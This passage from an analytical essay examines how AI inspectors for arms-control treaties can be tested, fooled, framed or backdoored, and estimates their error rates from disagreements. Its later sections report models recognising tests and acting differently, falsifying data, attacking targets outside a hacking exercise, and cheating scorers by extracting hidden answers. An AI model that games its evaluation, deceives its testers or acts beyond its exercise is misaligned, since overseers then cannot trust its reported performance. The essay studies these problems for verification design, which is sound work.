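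Several parties might want to frame a compliant state. Its rival might want an excuse to leave the treaty, or a third country might want to turn the two against each other. A state that planned to cheat could even frame itself first, since a few false alarms would discredit the inspector.

A government that fears being cheated will care most about the hiding exercise, and one that fears a false accusation will care most about the framing exercise. Both results still belong in one report, because lowering the threshold for flagging a violation makes hiding harder but framing easier. Both exercises have to use the same version of the inspector at the same threshold, or a developer could lower the threshold for the hiding exercise and raise it for the framing exercise.

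Tests of programs that detect fake satellite images show how much a one-sided report can conceal. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, tested five programs that judge whether an overhead image is genuine or AI-generated. They first used images similar to the training data, then introduced fakes from unfamiliar image generators, and finally added genuine images from unfamiliar sources. The table gives the results for four of the programs; the fifth did poorly throughout.

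| Program | Familiar images: fakes missed / genuine images called fake | New generators | New generators and new genuine sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 1% / 1% | 21% / 2% | 21% / 18% |
| Co-SPY | 0% / 10% | 17% / 11% | 17% / 46% |
| DINOv3-sup | 1% / 1% | 28% / 3% | 28% / 7% |
| SimLBR | 5% / 7% | 22% / 8% | 22% / 21% |

The programs missed many more fakes when these came from new generators, but raised hardly any extra false alarms. New sources of genuine images caused only false alarms. Of the four programs, Co-SPY missed the fewest fakes among unfamiliar images, but it also called nearly half of the genuine ones fake. In arms control, that mistake could mean discarding a picture that proves a violation or one that clears an innocent state. Nobody had designed these fakes to beat these programs, so a determined opponent would probably fool them more often.

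### The average and the weakest point

Suppose there are ten equally common methods of cheating. The inspector detects nine of them 99% of the time and the tenth only 10% of the time. Its average detection rate is

(9 × 0.99 + 0.10) / 10 = 0.901

or about 90%. This is the right figure for a cheat who picks a method at random. A cheat who knows about the tenth method will use it every time and face a detection rate of 10%. If each attempt is independent, it has a 59% chance of getting away with five violations in a row. A cheat who picked at random each time would have a chance of about 1 in 100,000.

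Improving the average may not help either. If the developers raise the nine good rates to 100%, the average goes up to 91%, but the cheat who knows the weak method still has a 10% chance of being caught. The important figure against a well-informed opponent is the lowest detection rate for any method that opponent can use. For false alarms, the important figure is the highest false-positive rate for any kind of innocent site that someone could make look suspicious.

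Gaps like this are common in practice. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports on a program that identifies vehicles in radar images. It was right 87.9% of the time overall, but 99% for a bulldozer and 76.1% for the T-72 tank. Nearly all the errors on the T-72 and the older T-62 seem to come from confusing the two, because accuracy rises to 92.1% when both count as tanks. That confusion would matter little under a treaty that limited all tanks equally, but it would be a serious problem under one that banned only the T-72.

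Worst-case figures can also be too pessimistic to be useful. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed printed patterns that make image-recognition programs miss vehicles seen from above. In simulation, a single pattern meant for every vehicle worked on 42% of a sample of 24, while patterns tailored to each picture worked on all 24. The researchers call the second result an upper bound, because no real attacker could design a pattern using the same picture that the program will later analyze. But it suggests that an opponent with unlimited knowledge could push the detection rate of many current systems close to zero. If every inspector scored zero, the figure would not help two governments choose an inspector.

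The report on a red-teaming exercise therefore has to state how much the attacker knew about the model, how many attempts it had, and what it could build and afford. A very expensive evasion method is less of a threat than a cheap one with the same detection rate. Governments should still assume a capable opponent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect attempts to subvert verification to come from states with ample resources.

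### Attacks in simulation and on real objects

Most published attacks have been tested only in simulation. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, fooled a radar classifier in 69.1% of simulated cases by placing a few metal reflectors on and around the target. The simulated attackers knew the classifier completely but did not know the radar's viewing angle. The researchers point out that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar imaging system.

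Attackers have gone further with ordinary cameras. In Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), adding a designed pattern to the images cut the precision score of an overhead vehicle detector from 56% to about 6%. A random pattern of the same size cut the score to 20%, so much of the damage came from covering part of the car, whatever the pattern.

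Woo and Lee then printed the patterns and filmed three real cars from about 40 and 60 metres up. The detector's confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car, the light and the pattern. The type of pattern that reduced confidence most in simulation was less effective than the other on real cars, so a red team that works only in simulation may warn about the wrong method. They collected 7,351 video frames, but these came from three cars in two places, so there were far fewer independent trials.

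An opponent that controls the sensor doesn't need to fool the AI, as the rigged laboratory instruments in FT-34 showed. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, tested a defence on three radiation detectors. They installed malicious code that added false counts only on Sundays. A host with such code could remove some nuclear material before an inspection and still show a normal reading.

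Because the tampering affected the detector only on Sundays, an inspector who tested it on a random day would miss the tampering six times out of seven. The researchers therefore ran each detector 100 times with random settings, including the clock, and compared the results with those of a detector that nobody could have tampered with. The readings stood out clearly when the clock was set to a Sunday.

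This defence can also miss tampering or raise false alarms. If the code had been active for only one hour of the week, there would have been about a 55% chance that all 100 runs missed that hour. Untampered detectors differed from each other, so the researchers had to spot the tampering by eye instead of setting a simple alarm threshold. They warn that differences in the surroundings could cause false alarms.

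### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack that others can repeat proves that a weakness exists, at least under the test conditions, but a failed attack proves much less. Shrestha and colleagues printed one of their patterns, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. The pattern never worked in the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated range of heights.

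The formula for a perfect test score also applies to an unbroken run of failures. With 21 failed attacks, the upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 13.3%. The simulated success rate was 12.1%, which is below that bound, so the test could not show that the attack works less well on real objects than in simulation. If the true rate were 12.1%, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. The researchers estimate that they would need around 100 trials to tell a rate of 12.1% from zero.

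The 13.3% bound may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven poses. Pairs that share a pose may be so similar that the 21 count as little more than seven independent trials, which would raise the bound to as much as 35%. The researchers also warn against applying their result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

An attack may also fail because the attackers made a mistake. One of the models that Shrestha and colleagues attacked seemed immune, because their pattern succeeded only 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary decal. They then found that their method of designing the pattern had not been working on this model. After they fixed it, the success rate was 5.9%. If they had stopped at the first result, they might have recommended the model as safe.

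Sometimes the inspector resists an attack for a bad reason. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) describes radar classifiers that seem robust because they rely more on the background than on the target. Disguising a missile may not fool such a classifier, but moving the missile to a different field might.

Red teams choose their attempts, so the share that succeed doesn't measure how often the inspector errs in ordinary inspections. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends combining red-teaming with conventional testing for a fuller assessment. For an arms-control inspector, the shared test cases would supply the error rates, and the red teams would look for kinds of cheating that those cases left out.

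### Why a state might keep a flaw secret

A red team that works for a government may report failure when it has succeeded. If Chinese experts find a way to hide a launcher from the shared inspector, Beijing can disclose the method so that the developers can fix the inspector, or keep it secret in case China wants to cheat later. Beijing has the same choice if they find a way to frame the United States. The rival has no direct way to tell a team that found nothing from one that is keeping quiet.

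Let *V* be the value to a state of being able to use the flaw itself, *L* its loss if the rival uses it, *q* the chance that the rival finds it too, and *R* any reward for disclosure. If disclosure leads to a repair, it pays to disclose when

*R* + *q* × *L* > *V*

Suppose *V* and *L* are both worth 100 and the state puts *q* at 20%. The reward must then be worth more than 80, which is a lot to offer in exchange for a military advantage. Rewards work best on states that don't intend to cheat, but those states have a *V* close to zero and would disclose the flaw without one.

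Rewards may still help persuade an undecided government to report a flaw, particularly if they are something it values, such as the right to extra inspections. The size of the reward should depend on how serious the flaw is and on whether both sides can reproduce it, or the teams will submit dozens of trivial ones. Independent experts might be easier to persuade, since they cannot use the flaw themselves, though one of the governments could offer them more than the reward.

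If one side discloses its list of flaws first, the other can copy it and claim to have found the same flaws. The two sides can prevent this by exchanging digital commitments to their lists, as they would for planted violations, and then revealing the lists on the same day, though either side can still leave flaws off its list.

Comparing the lists gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose the American team lists 20 flaws and the Chinese team 15, with 10 on both lists. The Chinese team found half of the flaws on the American list, so if the teams searched independently, it probably found about half of all flaws. That implies about 30 flaws in total, of which the teams have found 25. Now suppose the Chinese team hides the five flaws that only it found. All 10 flaws on its list are then on the American list too, and the same calculation gives a total of 20. The teams would seem to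 have found every flaw, while China kept five secret ways to defeat the inspector. China would not know in advance which flaws the Americans had missed, but it could make a good guess by choosing the obscure ones, which are also the most useful to keep secret.

Disclosing a flaw makes things worse until the developers repair it, because both states then know a method that can fool the inspector. The deadline for revealing flaws should therefore come with a deadline for repairing them, and human inspectors or other sensors would have to guard against that method until then.

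Repairs are often incomplete. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tried to improve a program that recognises military vehicles but does much worse when they are camouflaged. They used image generators to add camouflage to the training pictures and retrained the program. On 303 real photographs, its score rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, but by only 4.4 for multi-spectral camouflage, which was harder to imitate because the image generators had been trained on so little of it. A state that discloses an unusual trick may therefore have to supply examples as well as a description.

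After each repair, both sides need to repeat both exercises. A program that has learned to find vehicles under branches might start to mistake ordinary bushes for vehicles, and only a new framing exercise would reveal this error. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about technical systems for checking agreements on AI itself. They expect states to be able to get around most of these systems until much more research is done, and say pilot programmes and red-teaming could drive that research.

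Repeated rounds also reduce the value of a secret flaw, because retraining may remove it by accident. The state that kept the flaw secret can't be sure it still works without testing it again. If both sides may attack the inspector only in a joint laboratory, testing the flaw would reveal it to the other side. But teams with their own copies of the model can make far more attempts and will find more flaws. The two sides could hand out copies of early versions and restrict access to the final one, but some flaws in the early versions would remain in the final one. Shrestha and colleagues found that patterns designed against one model also had some effect on a closely related one.

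These incentives don't help if a state built the flaw in from the start. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a flaw in it that no practical amount of testing will find. Cruder tampering can also escape notice if the same party supplies the test. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026), a radar classifier trained on images with altered backgrounds scored 99.86% on test images altered in the same way, but 82.18% on clean ones. Test images from the rival would have exposed that problem. To prevent a flaw that testing cannot find, both sides would have to supervise the training, as the Chinese researchers proposed for their warhead network.

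## Can error rates be inferred from disagreements between inspectors?

Test cases, planted violations, declared weapons and red teams all need somebody who knows the right answer. Doctors often have to assess a test without knowing for certain who has the disease, because the most accurate test may be too dangerous or expensive to give to everyone. Statisticians have therefore worked out how to estimate error rates from the way several fallible examiners agree and disagree. This method could appeal to two rivals, since neither would have to accept the other's account of any single case.

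Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate examiners' error rates without knowing the correct answers. The analyst first guesses the truth about each case, for example by majority vote, and calculates each examiner's error rates as if the guess were right. The analyst then uses those rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to the more accurate examiners, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, report that Dawid and Skene tried the method on five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery. Researchers still use it on AI systems.

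Inferring error rates from disagreements over yes-or-no verdicts takes at least three examiners. Three examiners' verdicts can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: three detection rates, three false-positive rates and the base rate. With two examiners, there are only three independent numbers for five unknowns. But Hui and Walter showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) that two are enough if they examine two groups with different rates of disease.

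### Six numbers for six unknowns

Suppose inspectors A and B judge the same two groups of sites. A has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and B has rates of 80% and 10%. The first group is former weapons plants, 30% of which are in violation, and the second is ordinary factories, 5% of which are. (Real base rates would probably be much lower.) The analyst knows none of these six numbers and sees only the verdicts.

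If the inspectors make their mistakes independently, both will correctly report a violation at 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 21.6% of the weapons plants and wrongly report one at 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.35%, for a total of 21.95%. The other shares are calculated the same way.

| Verdicts | Weapons plants | Factories |
|---|---|---|
| Both report a violation | 21.95% | 4.075% |
| Only A does | 8.55% | 5.175% |
| Only B does | 9.05% | 9.425% |
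| Neither does | 60.45% | 81.325% |

Treating A as correct and marking B against it can overstate how often B misses violations. At the factories, B misses a fifth of the violations, but it confirms only 44% of A's alarms (4.075 out of 9.25), so it would seem to miss more than half. Most of these apparent misses are A's false alarms.

We can recover the true rates from the table. Let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the two base rates, and let *x* = *b*₁ − *b*₂. Let *u* be A's detection rate minus its false-positive rate, and *v* the same difference for B.

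1. A reports violations at 30.5% of the weapons plants and 9.25% of the factories. If A is equally accurate in both groups, only the difference in base rates can explain the gap, so *x* × *u* = 0.2125. For B, the shares are 31% and 13.5%, so *x* × *v* = 0.175.
2. If the two inspectors' alarms had nothing to do with each other, they would coincide at 0.305 × 0.31 = 9.455% of the weapons plants. They actually coincide at 21.95%, an excess of 0.12495. With independent errors, the excess comes only from both inspectors responding to real violations, and it equals *b*₁(1 − *b*₁) × *u* × *v*. The excess for the factories is 0.0282625.
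3. Multiplying the two results of step 1 gives *x*² × *u* × *v* = 0.0371875. Dividing each excess by this number removes *u* and *v*, leaving *b*₁(1 − *b*₁) = 3.36*x*² and *b*₂(1 − *b*₂) = 0.76*x*².
4. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *x*(1 − *b*₁ − *b*₂) = 2.6*x*², so *b*₁ + *b*₂ = 1 − 2.6*x*. Since *b*₁ − *b*₂ = *x*, it follows that *b*₁ = 0.5 − 0.8*x*.
5. Putting this into the first equation of step 3 gives 0.25 − 0.64*x*² = 3.36*x*², so *x*² = 0.0625 and *x* is either 0.25 or −0.25.

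Taking *x* = 0.25 gives base rates of 30% and 5%. Then *u* is 0.2125/0.25 = 0.85, A's false-positive rate is 0.305 − 0.3 × 0.85 = 5%, and its detection rate is 90%. The same steps give B a false-positive rate of 10% and a detection rate of 80%.

Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory cultures, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, close to those estimates. This was an easy case because the estimated infection rates differed widely, at about 3% in one group and 72% in the other. The cultures provided no check on the false alarms.

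### The mirror solution

The other solution, *x* = −0.25, fits the table equally well. It puts the base rates at 70% and 95%, A's detection rate at 5% and its false-positive rate at 90%, and B's corresponding rates at 10% and 80%. In this solution, "violation" and "compliance" are swapped, and both inspectors are usually wrong.

No amount of data can rule this out, so the analyst has to assume that at least one inspector raises the alarm more often at violations than at compliant sites. Hui and Walter thought this assumption reasonable for any test of practical value. Methods for larger panels need a similar assumption. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), which combines programs that look for unusual particle collisions, assumes that more than half of them do better than guessing.

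Two governments could probably accept this assumption, since nobody would install an inspector they believed was wrong nine times out of ten. The assumption that the inspectors err independently is much harder to defend.

### When both inspectors make the same mistakes

Hui and Walter expected tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, to make independent errors. By that reasoning, one arms-control inspector could use seismic recordings and the other satellite images. But a state that muffles its explosion may well hide its tunnel too, so both inspectors could miss the same explosion. Walter and Irwig describe the same difficulty in medicine, where some patients are easy for everyone to diagnose and others are borderline.

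Suppose three-quarters of the violations are clumsy and both inspectors catch all of them. The rest are careful, and A catches 60% of these and B 20%. Their overall detection rates are still 90% and 80%, but they now miss 8% of violations together, instead of the 2% that independence would imply. Suppose too that blasting at mines tends to set off both inspectors, so that 3% of compliant sites draw an alarm from both, instead of 0.5%. An analyst who still assumed independence would get these results:

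| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A's detection rate | 90% | 98.3% |
| A's false-positive rate | 5% | 1.7% |
| B's detection rate | 80% | 86.8% |
| B's false-positive rate | 10% | 7.3% |
| Base rate, weapons plants | 30% | 29.8% |
| Base rate, factories | 5% | 7.8% |

Both inspectors look better than they are, and A seems to miss only about a sixth as many violations as it does. The analyst couldn't detect the error from the result, because six unknowns can be adjusted to fit six numbers perfectly. In the extreme case, two copies of one inspector never disagree, and the method would give both a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero, however bad they were.

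Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found that when two of three observers share errors, those two appear more accurate than they are and the third appears less accurate. If two AI models made the same mistakes and a good human analyst disagreed with them, the human could appear to be the least accurate of the three.

Shared errors can also make the method measure the wrong thing. If both inspectors react to any underground explosion, their agreement will separate explosions from everything else. The resulting "detection rate" will be for explosions of any kind, but verifying a treaty that bans only nuclear explosions requires the detection rate for nuclear ones.

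With four inspectors, the verdicts from one group of sites supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and analysts can use the six left over to test whether the errors look independent. Walter and Irwig caution that such a test can easily miss a problem. Analysts can also include shared errors in the calculation, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does for panels of AI judges, but this adds unknowns. With only two inspectors, extra groups of sites don't provide enough information to solve for those unknowns. Every group mixes violating and compliant sites, so its figures combine the same two patterns of verdicts in different proportions. Separating the two patterns requires either an assumption about the errors or some cases with known answers.

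### How often AI models err together

Recent studies suggest that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

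Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This made models weaker than the judge look better than they were, because the judge marked its own mistakes as correct when another model repeated them. It also made stronger models look worse. Two rivals who used one AI inspector to grade another would have the same problem.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

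The correction for near-copies of a test case also applies to near-copies of an inspector. Nine models with this correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method and another way of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

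Some of these items are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with the majority is not always wrong. But Kohli allowed for how much people disagreed about each item, and this explained only about 7% of the gap. The panel included American models and Chinese models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Even the least similar pair of models had an error correlation of 0.16, so giving each rival its own national model would not by itself make their errors independent.

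Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

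These figures come from models judging text, and nobody has published similar ones for AI inspectors judging seismic or satellite data. Still, the invented inspectors in the table above had error correlations of 0.5 at violations and 0.38 at compliant sites, no higher than those Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured, so the distortion in that table is a realistic size.

Hossain and colleagues found much weaker correlations, about 0.07, between these advanced models and older, smaller ones. Adding five small models to six advanced ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models were much less accurate, and the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three advanced models alone. Rivals might have to accept a less accurate panel to estimate its errors properly. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring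 shared errors on a small set of trusted examples. Jointly built test cases could serve as those examples.

### Do the two groups really differ only in their base rates?

Hui and Walter's method also requires each inspector to have the same error rates in both groups. Suppose the inspectors err independently again, but A's false-positive rate is 10% at the weapons plants, perhaps because it misreads old bunkers, and still 5% at the factories. The calculation gives A a false-positive rate of 4.3%, lower than its real rate in either group. It also puts B's detection rate at 71% instead of the real 80%, although B's performance hasn't changed.

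A state accused of cheating could use this weakness to reject the whole estimate. If it maintains that no site is in violation, both base rates are zero, and it has to explain the extra alarms at the weapons plants some other way. It could say that those sites look more suspicious to both inspectors, which would fit the verdicts perfectly. The rivals would then be arguing about the assumptions instead of individual sites, and would be no closer to agreement.

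Dishonest verdicts create another difference between the groups. Suppose B belongs to the state that owns the weapons plants, and the state deletes half of B's alarms there. The calculation then gives A an impossible detection rate of 216%, which is a useful warning. Software that limits its answers to between 0% and 100% could hide this warning, so the raw result should be published as well. If the state deleted only one alarm in ten, every estimate would stay between 0% and 100%, and there would be no such warning.

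A state could also make its inspector seem highly accurate by copying the other inspector's verdicts, since agreement counts as evidence of accuracy. Both sides should therefore commit to their verdicts before seeing each other's, using the same kind of digital commitment that would protect a planted violation.

### Too few violations to count

The worked example used exact expected shares, but real counts vary by chance, and this variation strongly affects the method when violations are rare. Suppose each group has 1,000 sites, with 10 violations in one and 5 in the other. On average, Inspector A would raise 58.5 alarms in the first group and 54.25 in the second. The calculation depends on this difference of about four alarms, but chance typically shifts it by about ten. Roughly a third of the time, the group with more violations would produce fewer alarms.

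Medical studies have the same problem even with far more cases. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung's lining. The method estimated that about 5% of the men, or roughly 90, had the condition and that the first radiologist missed 23.5% of them, but the true miss rate could have been anywhere from about 2% to 45%. The estimated false-positive rate was much more precise, at 1.1% plus or minus about 0.8 points, because so many of the men did not have the condition. An arms-control inspector's miss rate would probably also be harder to estimate than its false-positive rate.

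The second radiologist seemed less accurate than the other two. Walter and Irwig note that this might be true, or that the other two might have made the same errors. The data were not enough to tell which explanation was right.

*Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* plans a trial with 80,000 samples for a cattle tuberculosis test that almost never gives a false alarm. The trial would need only half as many if the test worked equally well in vaccinated and unvaccinated animals. No arms-control treaty covers close to that many sites, but an inspector that judged every seismic event in a region might accumulate that many cases after some years.

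### What a disagreement proves

If two inspectors give opposite verdicts on the same site, at least one of them is wrong. This conclusion assumes only that the question has a right answer, and requires no assumptions about independence, base rates or honesty.

The disagreement rate also gives a minimum error rate for the worse inspector. In the original example, the inspectors disagree about 17.6% of the weapons plants, and exactly one of them is wrong each time. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 17.6%, so the worse inspector is wrong about at least 8.8% of the plants. The true error rates are 6.5% for A and 13% for B, which add up to more than 17.6% because both inspectors are wrong about some plants. In the version with shared errors, each inspector is as accurate as before, but they disagree about only 10.5% of the plants, so the minimum for the worse inspector drops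 to about 5%.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this idea into "no-knowledge alarms". In one example, GPT-4 and another grader compared 25 pairs of AI responses and called each pair a win for the first response, a win for the second or a tie. GPT-4 called three ties and the other grader called ten. From such totals alone, Corrada-Emmanuel calculated that no possible answer key would put both graders above 46% accuracy on all three kinds of answer. Anyone who required at least 50% on each kind would therefore know that at least one grader had failed, even without knowing the right answer to any comparison.

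The alarm does not identify which grader is faulty or which kind of answer it gets wrong. Any level of accuracy on a single kind of answer is compatible with some possible answer key, so in arms control, disagreement alone can't distinguish missed violations from false reports of violations. Corrada-Emmanuel adds that an alarm may mean the test has no correct answer key. If two governments read the treaty's wording differently, both inspectors might describe the site correctly and still reach opposite verdicts.

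Agreement between inspectors proves even less than disagreement, because inspectors who agree may all be wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a common measure of disagreement gives a score of zero to both a panel that is unanimously right and one that is unanimously wrong. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them.

Disagreement can still help rivals decide where to send human inspectors, but they should also visit a random sample of the sites that both AI inspectors cleared. In the example with shared errors, both would clear 640 of 1,000 weapons plants, including 24 with violations. Visiting 100 of those 640 at random would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 24. Among 1,000 factories, both would clear 840, including four with violations, and 100 random visits to those would have only about a 40% chance of including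 one of the four.

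## Would an inspector that passes its tests do as well in real inspections?

Random visits to cleared sites check an inspector's real work. Most other methods test it on cases that somebody built or chose, and assume it will perform the same way in real inspections. That assumption is safe for a set of scales, but an AI model may be able to distinguish tests from real inspections. It may also have learned to satisfy whoever marks its answers, or its developers may have updated it since the test.

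The evidence for this comes from general-purpose language models, which write text and code and can carry out long tasks on their own. Nobody has published such measurements for an arms-control inspector, and a narrow program that only classifies radiation readings may not behave this way at all.

### How well models recognise a test

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues first measured it systematically in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed nine models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and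 perfect recognition gives 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. Even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues then tested 12 models on 746 records and got scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The two studies used different records and questions, so comparing their scores can't show how much models have improved since 2025. Some of the signal also had nothing to do with testing. Among records of real use, the identity of the model that wrote them explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

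These scores come from asking a model directly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. The tests a model mentions without being asked give a lower limit, since it may notice others and not mention them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures of the second kind. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had its new model, Astra, redo the last step of each, while another AI simulated the software tools' responses. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original records. A mixture of models produced those records, so the last figure is not directly comparable. Apollo Research, an outside tester, also designed scenarios to tempt models into deception or sabotage.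 In these, the figure for Astra was 41.1% at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

### What recognition does to the error rates

A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently, and there is some evidence that models do. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments in which explicit reasoning about tests could reduce a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them.

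Apollo ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data in 17 of the runs. If sampling error were the only uncertainty, the true rate would be below 0.3%. But Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra, because Astra so often recognised tests and Apollo had only three days. More runs would have reduced the sampling error, but they would not have shown what Astra does when it doesn't suspect a test.

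Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in real use. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises, and in 60 of 499 runs it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only when it was right about that, the test exaggerates the danger, but the institute does not yet know whether it did. Models from other developers have wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before attacking them.

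Suppose an inspector recognises 90% of staged violations as tests and mistakes 10% of real violations for tests. It takes more care when it suspects a test and misses 1% of those violations, but it misses 20% of the rest. Then

miss rate in the test = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

miss rate in real inspections = 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1%

Extra care during tests would probably make the inspector's false-positive rate look too low as well. If the inspector instead became careless during tests because nothing was at stake, both error rates would look too high.

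A model could distort the result even by reasoning correctly. If half the objects in a test are fakes, a model that recognises the test should expect many violations. Suppose it gets readings ten times as likely from a violation as from an innocent object. In the test, the chance of a violation is then 10/11, or 91%. Under a treaty with 5 violations among 1,000 sites, the same readings give a chance of just under 5%. An inspector that reports a violation whenever the chance exceeds 50% would report the object in the test and clear it in the field. Airport screeners who rarely see a gun similarly become less inclined to report one. The test would therefore underestimate the inspector's misses in the field and overestimate its false alarms. To avoid this, the inspector could report only how strongly the evidence favours a violation, and each government could apply its own estimate of the base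 rate.

### Pleasing the scorer

Developers often train models by rewarding answers that an automatic scorer marks as correct, so a model can learn to satisfy the scorer without doing the task. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, saw this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating.

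| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report. METR said this had not changed its conclusions, but a government would be foolish to accept a test of an inspector if its rival had the same right over the report.

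Cheating doesn't always affect scores this much. Anthropic found three more cases in which its Claude Opus 4.6 model had solved web-browsing problems in unintended ways. Marking those answers wrong lowered the model's score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

The most extreme case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

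An arms-control test could have the same problem. Suppose an inspector catches 270 of 300 fakes from the sensor readings, catches another 24 because somebody left the answers in the files, and misses 6. Its miss rate is 2% if those 24 count as catches, 10% if they count as misses, and 2.2% if the testers discard them. The inspector might have caught some of the 24 without the answers, so its true miss rate on this set is between 2% and 10%. The two governments should agree on the scoring rule before the test, or each will choose the rule that favors it.

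Some gaming would leave no evidence in the files. If American and Chinese officials jointly graded the inspector's written explanations during training, it could learn to answer "inconclusive" because that answer rarely annoys either side.

### Clues that nobody labelled

An AI inspector can do worse in real inspections than in tests even if it has no concept of a test. Suppose a joint group stages violations by parking mock launchers at military bases. Because the group has only a few weeks and a small budget, it uses the same trucks each time and always delivers on a weekday. An inspector trained on earlier examples of these staged violations might learn to recognise the delivery instead of the launcher. A government that was cheating might bring in the parts over several years, along with ordinary supplies, and the inspector would miss them.

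Testers would probably record the type of launcher, the camouflage and the weather, so they could check whether any of these affected the error rate. They couldn't check the effect of anything nobody recorded. A cheating state might therefore escape detection by luck, without searching for the inspector's weakest point or knowing what the inspector had learned.

### Making tests look like real work

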